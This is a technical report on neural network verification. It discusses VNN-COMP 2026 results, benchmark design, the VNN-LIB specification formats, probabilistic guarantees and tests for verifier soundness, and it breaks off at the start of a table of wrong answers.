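The regular track had 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The table shows the four verifiers that solved the most instances, along with a deliberately simple program called SuperSimple. An instance counts as solved if the verifier proved the property or refuted it with a counterexample.

| Verifier | Solved | Share of 3,373 | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
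| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 544 | 1,007 |

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, wrote SuperSimple to find out how many instances basic techniques can solve. The program first looks for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that brings the network closest to a violation. If that fails, it computes linear bounds of the kind that proved g ≤ 5, then tries to tighten them by adjusting the slopes of the lines. It never splits a problem into cases, so it returns "unknown" whenever the bounds are too loose.

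SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The more elaborate techniques therefore matter mainly for proofs. More than half of SuperSimple's successes came from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters each. Excluding that benchmark lowers SuperSimple's success rate from 46% to 32%, but lowers α,β-CROWN's only from 94% to 91%. SuperSimple also solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark no longer separates good verifiers from basic ones.

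α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it left unsolved, 77 involve vision transformers, which are discussed below, and another 113 come from four sets of image classifiers.

These figures cannot be compared directly with those of earlier years, because the benchmarks and the tracks they are assigned to can change from year to year. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to measure progress over time.

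### A verifier written by an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second overall with 2,279 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The program combines known techniques, including bound propagation, exact optimization and adjustable linear bounds, with a branch-and-bound procedure for GPUs that its developers call "maybe new".

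The same two researchers were on the team that entered nnenum, an older verifier from the same university. It solved 1,378 instances. Comparing the two verifiers exaggerates the benefit of the coding tool, because nnenum ran without a GPU and on only 13 benchmarks. The comparison still suggests that a small group no longer needs years of programming to build a competitive verifier. One of the two researchers, Stanley Bak, has worked on verification for years and helps organize the competition, so the result is not evidence that a beginner could do the same.

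Vibecheck solved few instances that had defeated its rivals. TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, was the only regular benchmark on which it solved more instances than α,β-CROWN, where it led by 178 to 177. Both programs did poorly on the vision transformers. These results suggest that much of the remaining difficulty in verifying larger networks lies in the known methods and the computation they require, rather than in programming effort. Verification competitions suit AI coding tools unusually well, since a developer can run each new version on public benchmarks and see at once whether it solves more.

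### Large networks and narrow questions

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the table below, "inputs" means the number of input values that can vary, and the last column gives the results of α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 80 of 80 |
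| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A sentence keeps its label when reworded | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice to an aircraft obeys safety rules | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its label when every pixel can change slightly | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same as above | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The output stays above or below a given number | 32 of 32 |
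| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The generated image shows an obstacle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | An image keeps its label when one or more pixels change | 18 of 18 |

Several of the largest networks have very few inputs, so a verifier can split the input set instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of two inputs ten times gives about a million pieces, which a GPU can check, whereas halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs just once gives 2^3072 pieces, too many for any computer. The lattice networks are also simpler than their size suggests, since many of their weights are zero.

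VGG-16 is the largest network in the table and has a realistic number of inputs, but its benchmark starts with changes to a single pixel. Such a change leaves most neurons in the early layers unchanged, so the verifier has few unstable neurons to handle. Other instances allow changes to all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN solved those too. But the benchmark's description omits the size of these changes, and a proof for a tiny change to every pixel may be easier than one for a large change to a few.

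Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that bound propagation can handle networks with millions of neurons. As the permitted change to the input grows, though, more neurons become unstable and the linear bounds on each one become looser, so even branch and bound usually becomes less effective. Semidefinite programming can give tighter bounds, but they say it takes too much computation to be practical for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

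The difficulty of verification also depends on how distance is measured. Most competition problems limit the change to each pixel separately, which fits the intervals that verifiers compute. Chiu and colleagues instead limit the Euclidean length of the change. The permitted inputs then form a ball, and the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, that factor is about 55. A verifier that uses the box therefore has to cover changes far larger than any the specification allows.

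Their new method avoids much of this error. On five networks trained on the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, it raised the share of images proven robust by 17% to 57.5% compared with the best earlier methods. Those methods could process much larger networks, but they left many robust images unproven.

Very small networks can also be difficult. The drone controller has 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. It does this by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) is simply z. A network can compute the same value as

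2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

but both of these ReLUs are unstable. The function is unchanged, while the verifier has up to four combinations of signs to consider instead of one.

Benchmark designers sometimes shrink a network to make it manageable. YOLO is a family of object detectors, and the competition's version has a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. The input images are only 52 by 52 pixels. Verifiers must prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances, but we cannot infer from this whether it could verify the original detector.

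A verifier can also achieve a high success rate largely by refuting properties rather than proving them. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no verifier proved any property. In the extended track, it solved all 245 instances, 154 of them by refutation. A verifier can find a counterexample by running the network on well-chosen inputs, so the work of refutation grows much more slowly with network size than the work of proof.

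### How leaving out easy cases lowers the rate

Some choices make the competition harder than ordinary use. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a basic form of bound propagation could verify. As a result, SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark, although it found 33 counterexamples on one and 35 on the other. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 62% of the remaining images, and its rate on all images could be much higher.

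Kaulen's study, included in the report by Ladner and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be. He used certified training on six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier solved about 95% of these 60,000 instances. He then selected 60 of them for the competition, deliberately including 18 that it had failed to solve. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, or 63%. The average time limit was also shorter, at 360 seconds, so the selection may not explain the whole drop.

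The lower rate is more useful for comparing verifiers, because instances that every verifier can solve do not show which is better. Someone who wants to know how often verification would work on a particular classifier needs the rate on an unfiltered sample of its inputs.

### Certified training reduces the problem but does not remove it

The unfiltered results also matter in themselves, because certified training is supposed to produce networks that are easy to verify. In the table, ε is the permitted change per pixel, and "proven robust" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the label.

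| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven robust | Unsolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

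In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 instances remained unsolved, enough to leave unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. The standard network was proved robust on 66.04% of images and the wide one on 60.28%. If every unsolved image turned out to be robust, the wide network would lead, with 74.61% against 72.62%.

For CIFAR-10, far fewer instances were unsolved at the larger distance, but the networks trained for that distance were also less accurate. They label only about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with more than 83% for the networks trained for the smaller distance. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on certified training, since better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the guarantees in a reasonable time.

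### An earlier test with default settings

Researchers at Leiden University and their colleagues collected 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10, for *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024). They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user might. For each network they checked 100 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.012 (about 3/255) and limiting each instance to an hour. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time.

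The programs are now several years old, so their success rates do not describe the current state of the field. The results do show why it is useful to separate proofs from refutations. For ordinary ReLU networks, the three GPU-based verifiers together gave the following results:

| Networks | Instances | Solved | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 2,308 | 2,180 | 128 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2,364 | 102 | 2,262 |

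The verifiers solved similar shares of the two sets of instances, 92% and 95%. But most of the MNIST instances were robust, while the verifiers proved robustness for only 4% of the CIFAR-10 instances. A user seeking a guarantee for a CIFAR-10 classifier would almost always have received a counterexample instead.

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives another reason to treat the number of proofs with some caution. Verifiers sometimes disagreed, and some did not return counterexamples by default. The researchers counted such instances as proven.

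In the competitions, the type of layer could matter more than the size of the network. Many image classifiers use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Only one of the five verifiers that ran without a GPU supported max pooling, and it solved 5 of 400 MNIST instances and none of the 100 CIFAR-10 instances. The GPU-based verifiers did better, solving 128 and 64.

No verifier was best on everything. Without a GPU, VeriNet solved the most MNIST instances (1,799), but all five verifiers together solved 1,913. On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved the most (915), and all five together solved 972. König and colleagues therefore recommend running several verifiers side by side. A competition ranking can hide this benefit, because a verifier with a low total may still solve instances that the winner cannot.

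### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their central operation, attention, multiplies computed values by one another. If a lies between −1 and 1, then a·a lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Tighter methods avoid this error, but they still have to relax many products and exponentials at once.

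The competition's two vision transformers are small even for image classifiers. They have two or three layers and three attention heads (units that carry out attention in parallel), and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers replaced layer normalization, which rescales values by an amount computed from the current input, with batch normalization, which uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore a linear operation. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as the larger transformer.

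The verifier ACT reported proving all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. If correct, this would be a remarkable advance, but a false "proven" would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's designers removed images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT came tenth overall, and the organizers counted ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect, so its transformer result needs independent confirmation.

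safeNLP comes closer to language models, but it leaves the language model out of the proof. Its designers used a model called Sentence-BERT to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 30. They then trained a small classifier on these numbers, for instance to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. To represent different wordings, they altered each sentence in various ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout the box.

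α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 of these instances, with 418 proofs and 662 refutations. Neither result transfers directly to sentences. A new wording may produce a point outside the box, where the proof does not apply. And a counterexample inside the box may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

Researchers have begun to work on verifying language models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by the developers of NeuralSAT. Its subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models. But the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 contained no language model to test such a method on.

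### Guarantees that hold with high probability

One way to handle larger networks is to accept a weaker guarantee, as randomized smoothing does. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label.

The guarantee comes from the noise. Suppose each input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Moving the original input by a Euclidean distance of up to σ/2 changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.2, because the noisy copies before and after the move have very similar distributions. A label that wins 90% of the votes at the original input therefore wins at least 70% at every input within that distance, so the result of the vote cannot change.

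This argument does not depend on the network's internals, so it works for any network that one can run. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, and each prediction requires many runs. One can only estimate the 90% from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty. The noise can also make the network less accurate. Because the distance is Euclidean, small changes to every pixel add up to a large distance. In an image with 3,072 inputs, changing each by ε can move the image by about 55ε.

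Conformal methods rely on ranking instead. In the simplest form, we draw 999 random inputs from the permitted set and record the smallest value of h, which is positive when the output is acceptable. If we draw one more input in the same way, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the probability that it falls below the recorded minimum is at most 1 in 1,000. If that minimum is positive, the probability of a violation on the new input is also at most 1 in 1,000.

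The guarantee covers randomly drawn inputs, so it can miss a rare violation. For example, the claim that g, the small network used earlier, is at most 3.99 is false, because g is 4 at the point (0, 1). But the claim fails only in a tiny triangle next to that point. A random input lands there about once in 80,000 draws, so a sample of 999 inputs would miss the triangle about 99% of the time. That risk may be acceptable for random sensor noise, if the samples resemble the noise that occurs in use. The guarantee offers little protection against an attacker, who can look for (0, 1) directly.

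Two entrants in VNN-COMP 2026, NNV and n2v, offer conformal methods. NNV's developers say their conformal method handles large networks and inputs better but provides only probabilistic guarantees. The published results do not show which of NNV's answers, if any, came from that method.

Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for the largest and smallest outputs. If these do not violate the property being checked, it reports the property as proven, although its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It solved all 32 instances on the lattice networks, which have two inputs. On the image generators, which have five inputs, it solved 19 of 21 instances, and the organizers counted its other two answers as incorrect.

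## Which properties have been verified, and which cannot yet be written down

Most of the problems in VNN-COMP 2026 involved checking, in some form, whether a network's answer stays the same when a known input changes slightly. Far fewer involved checking whether a network obeys a rule that matters in its application, and very few involved comparing two runs of a network. Some of the properties people care about most, such as recognising pedestrians, are missing because nobody knows how to state them formally.

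### What the 30 benchmarks ask

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties into three classes. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, concern inputs near known examples. Domain-specific properties come from the meaning of the inputs and outputs, like the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead. Hyper-properties must hold for any input, however far from known examples, and usually compare several runs.

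The table sorts the competition's 30 benchmarks, including the six in the extended track, into finer categories. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of seven of the 30. Three of those seven have names that indicate their type, and the other four are in the last row.

| Type of property | Benchmarks | Instances | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness to pixel changes | 8 | 975 | Image classifiers, an object detector |
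| Local robustness to other changes | 3 | 1,252 | Reworded sentences, camera movement, slanted digits |
| Output stays in a range or obeys a rule | 5 | 368 | ACAS Xu, power grids, image generators |
| Control stability and safety | 3 | 142 | Drone controller, cruise control |
| Relations between two runs or two networks | 2 | 100 | Two variants of ACAS Xu |
| Several types in one benchmark | 3 | 376 | Database systems, wear of aircraft parts |
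| Artificial tests of verifiers | 2 | 160 | Logic puzzles, hidden counterexamples |
| Unknown | 4 | 245 | Malware classifiers |

Local robustness accounts for 2,227 of the 3,618 instances, or 62%. The malware benchmark probably belongs in this class too, which would raise the share to 66%. Without safeNLP's 1,080 short instances, local robustness falls from 62% to 45%, but it is still by far the largest class.

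Some properties in the third row matter more outside the competition than others. Engineers who designed collision-avoidance software wrote the original ACAS Xu properties. The competition checks four of them on 45 networks and six more on one network each, which gives 186 instances. For the lattice networks, however, a script picks a random number, and the verifier must check whether the output stays above or below it. Proving such a property is useful only for comparing verifiers.

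In the control benchmarks, checking a single step can guarantee behaviour over unlimited time. For the drone, a trained function V gives each state a number that is smallest at the target. Roughly, if every step lowers V, the drone approaches its target and stays there. The cersyve benchmark uses a similar argument for safety. If every state in a set is safe, and every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set, then a system that starts in the set never becomes unsafe. α,β-CROWN proved 6 of the 12 cersyve instances and refuted the other 6.

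Both arguments depend on knowing how one state leads to the next. In the drone benchmark, a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's motion predicts the next state, so verifiers do not have to handle the sines and cosines in the real equations. The proof therefore covers the network's approximation of the motion, and applies to a real drone only if that approximation is close enough.

A benchmark from Collins Aerospace combines several types of property for networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Verifiers must check whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, whether it moves in the right direction when readings shift, and whether it stays within an expected range. α,β-CROWN settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17, so verifiers can handle some realistic requirements once someone has written them down.

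### Rebuilding networks to fit the format

Several teams had to change their networks because VNN-LIB, the competition's specification format, could not express what they wanted to verify. For example, we found earlier that the small network g is at most x1 + 2·x2 + 2. A specification that can only compare outputs with fixed numbers cannot state this limit, because it depends on the inputs. The workaround is a larger network that carries x1 and x2 through to the end and outputs g − x1 − 2·x2. The specification then only has to require that this output is at most 2.

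**LinearizeNN** uses the same trick. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and the goal is to prove that simple linear formulas approximate this controller to within a known error. An added skip connection carries the inputs past the other layers to the output, and an added linear layer computes the difference between the controller's output and the formulas. Nine verifiers solved all 60 instances.

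**ml4acopf** concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid. The predictions should stay within physical limits, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line, and checking some of these limits requires sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has neither, so the designers added layers that calculate how badly each prediction violates the limits, and the specification only has to require that the violation stays below a threshold. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances, 62 of them with proofs. But the designers chose the thresholds, and the permitted changes in electricity demand, partly by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. A grid operator would need thresholds based on what the equipment can tolerate.

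The NN4Sys benchmark includes learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of models, in which the first model's prediction determines which model runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle switching between models, so NN4Sys uses one larger network instead. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys instances, which also cover other database tasks and video streaming.

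In LinearizeNN and ml4acopf, the original controller or predictor is still inside the larger network, so a proof applies to it as long as the added layers are correct. In NN4Sys, the proof applies only to the tree's replacement, not to the tree itself.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

A VNN-LIB file specifies the conditions a counterexample must meet, and the verifier searches for one. To prove that g is at most 5 for inputs between 0 and 1, the user asks for inputs in that range that make g exceed 5. If none exist, the property holds.

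Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input list and one output list. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users whose properties involved several networks had to merge them into one file. Verifiers then checked the merged file instead of the files that would run in practice, and they could not reuse bounds from one copy of a network for another. Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, so developers implemented incompatible variants.

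Version 2.0 lets a specification name several networks, give each one several inputs and outputs, and refer to values in hidden layers. A specification can state that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. It must also give a type for each value, such as 32-bit floating point. If the user chooses the type "real", the verifier may ignore rounding, and the user accepts that the proof may not hold for the program that runs.

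Accounts of the format's arithmetic differ. Ladner and colleagues say version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, and they present nonlinear operations as new in 2.0. Roy and colleagues say both versions support the same operations, namely addition, subtraction and multiplication. The accounts may differ because many programs never supported everything the loosely defined older version allowed. Version 2.0 can multiply two variables, which is a nonlinear operation, but it still has no sine or cosine. LinearizeNN could now do without its skip connection, while ml4acopf would still need its extra layers.

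Specifications also remain long. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that a robustness property that can be written in one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB for images with 792 input values. VNN-LIB 2.0 does not solve this problem because it still refers to numbers one at a time.

The new features have had little effect on the competition so far. Every benchmark in the regular track also came in a 1.0 version. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, required version 2.0, and they contain 200 of the 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN solved all 200, proving 80 and refuting 120, but at most five of the 13 verifiers solved any instances on each of these benchmarks.

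### Comparing two runs

Monotonicity is the simplest property that compares runs. It requires that raising a certain input never lowers the output. To check whether g is monotonic in x2, we take two copies of g with the same x1, give the second copy an equal or larger x2, and look for a case where its output is lower.

Bounding the copies separately does not help, because interval arithmetic gives each a range from 0 to 7 and so only limits their difference to between −7 and 7. But the copies share x1, so 3·x1 cancels in the difference, and the second copy's ReLU is never smaller than the first's. The output therefore never falls when x2 rises. It can fall when x1 rises; for example, g(0, 1) is 4 and g(1, 1) is 3. Verifiers have to track such connections across twice as many neurons as in a single run.

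The competition's two variants of ACAS Xu gave very different results. On the monotonicity variant, four verifiers refuted all 50 instances, so the results don't show how well they could prove monotonicity where it holds. The other variant appears to compare networks with the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 instances and refuted 4, while PyRAT proved 40. Such comparisons can help engineers check that a network's behaviour has barely changed after they retrain it or store its weights with fewer digits, but the ACAS Xu networks are small.

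**Global robustness** requires that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other receive the same label. Taken literally, this rules out every useful classifier on a continuous range of inputs, because the label has to change somewhere between two inputs with different labels, and inputs on either side of that point can be as close together as we like.

Cordeiro and colleagues point to a weaker version by Athavale and colleagues (2024), which allows the label to change only near such boundaries. The earlier example, f(x) = 1 − |x|, is not globally robust for ε = 0.1 because it labels 0.95 positive and 1.05 negative. But its output never changes by more than the input does, so if the output is more than 0.1 from zero, changing the input by at most 0.1 cannot change the output's sign. The weaker property therefore holds for every x, although this does not show that the labels are correct.

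**Fairness** has several definitions, some much easier to verify than others. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) distinguishes individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar outputs, from group fairness, which requires outcomes to be spread across groups in proportion to the population.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than a fixed threshold, and 60% of one group but 40% of another earn more than that. People with equal incomes receive the same decision, but the groups' approval rates differ. If the lender lowers the threshold for the second group until the rates match, two people with the same income can receive different decisions.

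Individual fairness can be checked with the two-copy method. For example, a verifier can search for two applicants who differ only in sex but receive different decisions. But someone still has to decide which people count as similar, and a network can discriminate by ethnicity indirectly if it uses addresses that are closely linked to ethnicity. Group fairness concerns proportions of a population, which VNN-LIB cannot express directly because its queries only test whether inputs with certain properties exist.

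Research on verifying global robustness and fairness is under way. Dolcetti and colleagues mention work that uses generative models to verify global robustness, and NNV's developers list fairness among the properties their latest version covers. Roy and colleagues also list global robustness as a use for the new format's ability to declare identical networks. But none of the 23 competition benchmarks with published descriptions tests either property, so the competition results do not show how well current verifiers handle them.

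### Allowed inputs and real inputs

A specification's usefulness depends on which inputs it allows. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, checks whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. The concern is realistic, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at one metre per second covers 0.00001 metres in ten millionths of a second. The turn shifts the camera's aim by about 0.04 millimetres on an object ten metres away.

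Many small proofs could cover a larger movement. At this size, one centimetre along a single axis would take 500 proofs, which may well be feasible. Adding one degree of rotation would take 2,000 proofs for each of those positions, or a million in total. A real camera can also move and turn in other directions.

The movements may be small partly because of how the benchmark describes images. As the camera moves, all the pixels change together, but the specification only records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Suppose an image has two pixels with values t and 1 − t, where t depends on the camera's position and ranges from 0 to 1. The two values always add up to 1, but the specification would also allow both to be 1. A MetaRoom image has 5,376 such values. A proof for every image the specification allows still covers every real camera position within the limits, so the 93 proofs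 by α,β-CROWN are valid for those movements. The six counterexamples it found may be images that no camera position produces.

The same problem is more serious in safeNLP, which uses boxes around reworded sentences. The 30 numbers that represent a sentence can each vary freely within its box, but most of the resulting combinations may not correspond to any sentence. One of the two classifiers is supposed to recognise medical queries that a chatbot could answer harmfully, but its developer cannot tell from the number of refuted instances how many wordings would fool it.

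Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between meaningful objects and lists of numbers the embedding gap. It arises even for a yes-or-no input stored as 1 or 0, because specifications usually allow every value in between, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. A specification could require the value to be exactly 0 or 1, but each such input can double the number of cases to check.

Some benchmarks use a second network to describe realistic inputs. One attaches an image generator to a digit classifier to test slanted handwriting. The generator turns a few numbers that control the slant into an image, and the verifier checks every image that the permitted numbers can produce. This is closer to a real change in handwriting than letting each pixel vary independently within a fixed range. But the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include every real slanted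 digit.

### Why "recognises a pedestrian" has no specification

To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, we would first need to specify mathematically the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Nobody has a formula that picks out these images from their pixels. If somebody did, the formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, and the network would be unnecessary. People train networks for such tasks because they have examples but no general rule.

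The usual substitute, a collection of small regions around known images, leaves out many ordinary variations. When a photograph is shifted by one pixel, a pixel where a dark coat meets a white wall can change from black to white. That is a change of 255/255 on the usual scale, while the competition's robustness benchmarks for CIFAR-10 allow at most 8/255. The shifted photograph is therefore outside the region, although it shows the same person. A useless detector can also be locally robust, since a network that labels every image "pedestrian" never changes its label.

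Other tasks lack even an agreed notion of a correct answer. Dolcetti and colleagues give the example of programs that sort customers into groups, with no labelled data to check the results against. For a model that writes text, robustness would have to mean that similar prompts lead to similar texts, which requires a measure of how similar two texts are. Dolcetti and colleagues also suggest verifying that a model has not learned from copyrighted material. But two training sets could in principle produce the same network, so a proof about the network's outputs cannot show which one the developer used.

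Even a good specification for the network would not be enough to make a car safe. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the task into three proofs. For a car, the first would show that the network gives the right output for all permitted lists of numbers. Another would show that this implies the right answer for all relevant camera images, and the last that the car then brakes in time. They identify five gaps that stand in the way:

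- **Meaning.** The specification format and the file format for networks lacked precise definitions.
- **Embedding.** Proofs about lists of numbers do not automatically apply to the objects those numbers represent.
- **Implementation.** The program that runs may round differently from the network that the verifier analysed.
- **Certificates.** Few verifiers produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.
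- **Training.** The property that developers train for may differ from the one they later verify.

In 2025 they found no tool that addressed all five gaps, and some leading verifiers addressed none. VNN-LIB 2.0 has since narrowed the first gap. Roy and colleagues gave the specification language a precise meaning and checked its consistency with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. But ONNX, the file format for the networks, still has no formal definition. Their standard lets one be added for each ONNX version.

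Higher-level languages address other gaps. Vehicle lets users describe how numbers represent real objects, and it can pass verified properties of a network to a proof about the larger system. But neither Vehicle nor CAISAR, a similar language, can supply the missing definition of a pedestrian. A later section discusses attempts to write specifications using concepts that another network has learned.

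### What a partial specification is worth

A partial specification can reveal a fault even when the full one cannot be written down. A detector that stops detecting a pedestrian after an invisible change to the image does not recognise pedestrians reliably. The ACAS Xu rules do not define the best advice for every situation, but α,β-CROWN found violations in 47 of the 186 instances. A proof of local robustness, however, establishes only a small part of what we want.

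Proofs of limited properties are also common in ordinary software. A compiler can guarantee that a program never multiplies a number by a name, and it needs no information about the program's purpose to do so. Cordeiro and colleagues compare robustness to this kind of guarantee. But the compiler's guarantee covers every run of the program, while local robustness covers only inputs close to chosen examples. A new photograph will usually not be close to any of them, so the developer would have to run the verifier again on it.

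Partial specifications are most useful when they cover every input to which a rule applies. The ACAS Xu rules and the control benchmarks come close to this because their networks have only a few inputs, with clear physical meanings such as distance and speed. An engineer can describe a dangerous situation as a range of distances and speeds, but not as a range of pixel values.

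## Tests of whether verifiers' answers are correct

A verifier can report "proven" for a property that is false. One possible cause is a bug, such as a branch-and-bound procedure that skips a case. Another is rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic, which can move a bound to the wrong side of zero. Even a valid proof about the network as a mathematical function may not hold for the deployed program if that program computes slightly different numbers.

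Such errors are hard to notice, since most verifiers give no evidence for "proven" that a user could check.

### Planting counterexamples to catch bugs

Zhou and colleagues, who include developers of α,β-CROWN, built SoundnessBench to look for bugs in verifiers. They started with random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and gave each a random label. For half of these inputs, they chose a nearby point and trained the network to mislabel it, while also training the network to resist attacks. If a verifier then reports that every point near one of those inputs gets the same label as the input, the report must be false.

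The planted counterexamples had to be hard to find because many verifiers begin with a quick attack and, if it succeeds, answer "violated" without running the code that computes bounds. Zhou and colleagues limited how far training could raise the wrong label's score above the correct label's, since a large gap made the counterexample easier to find. They also trained against up to 300 recent attacks at once, because training against a new attack often undid earlier training. When they used only the latest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden.

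Researchers planted ten counterexamples in each of 26 networks and discarded those that stronger attacks could find, which left 206. In the two networks they examined more closely, inputs could be changed by up to 0.2 or 0.5, but the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input with the right label, so an attack can easily miss the small region where the label is wrong.

Three verifiers reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou did the same for 29 of 30 false properties of two vision transformers and a network with the smooth activation function tanh. No verifier reported a false proof for the 16 networks that used only ReLUs with ordinary convolutional or fully connected layers, so the bugs were in the code for less common operations.

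An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the average of the values at each position. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both relied on a library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In these networks it moved by a different distance, so the library computed bounds for the wrong network. The library's developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

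Comparing these two verifiers' answers would not have exposed the bug, because both verifiers used the faulty code. SuperSimple, the simple program that entered VNN-COMP 2026, uses the same library. Agreement among several verifiers is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

A verifier can also pass the test by proving very little. PyRAT made no false claims, but on the networks with average pooling it proved none of the instances without planted counterexamples. The absence of false claims on those networks is therefore little evidence that its pooling code is correct.

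Zhou and colleagues tested how serious a bug must be before the benchmark reveals it. They deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four networks. In one experiment, they had to shrink the permitted input range and the computed bounds by 26% to 50% before a verifier produced a false claim. In another, they made the verifiers discard random cases during branch and bound, and the first false claims appeared only when 38% to 45% of new cases were missing. A verifier that skipped a tenth of its cases would therefore probably have passed.

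### Wrong answers in the competition

Marabou's unsound results at VNN-COMP 2023 also involved vision transformers. The α,β-CROWN team had contributed the benchmark, and no participant could refute any of its properties, so comparing the verifiers' answers gave no reason to reject Marabou's 100% success.

On SoundnessBench, the same version returned "proven" for 39 of 40 transformer instances, including 19 of the 20 with planted counterexamples. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how Marabou interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but Zhou and colleagues write that the specific cause remains unknown.

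For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list the following errors in the regular track:

| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
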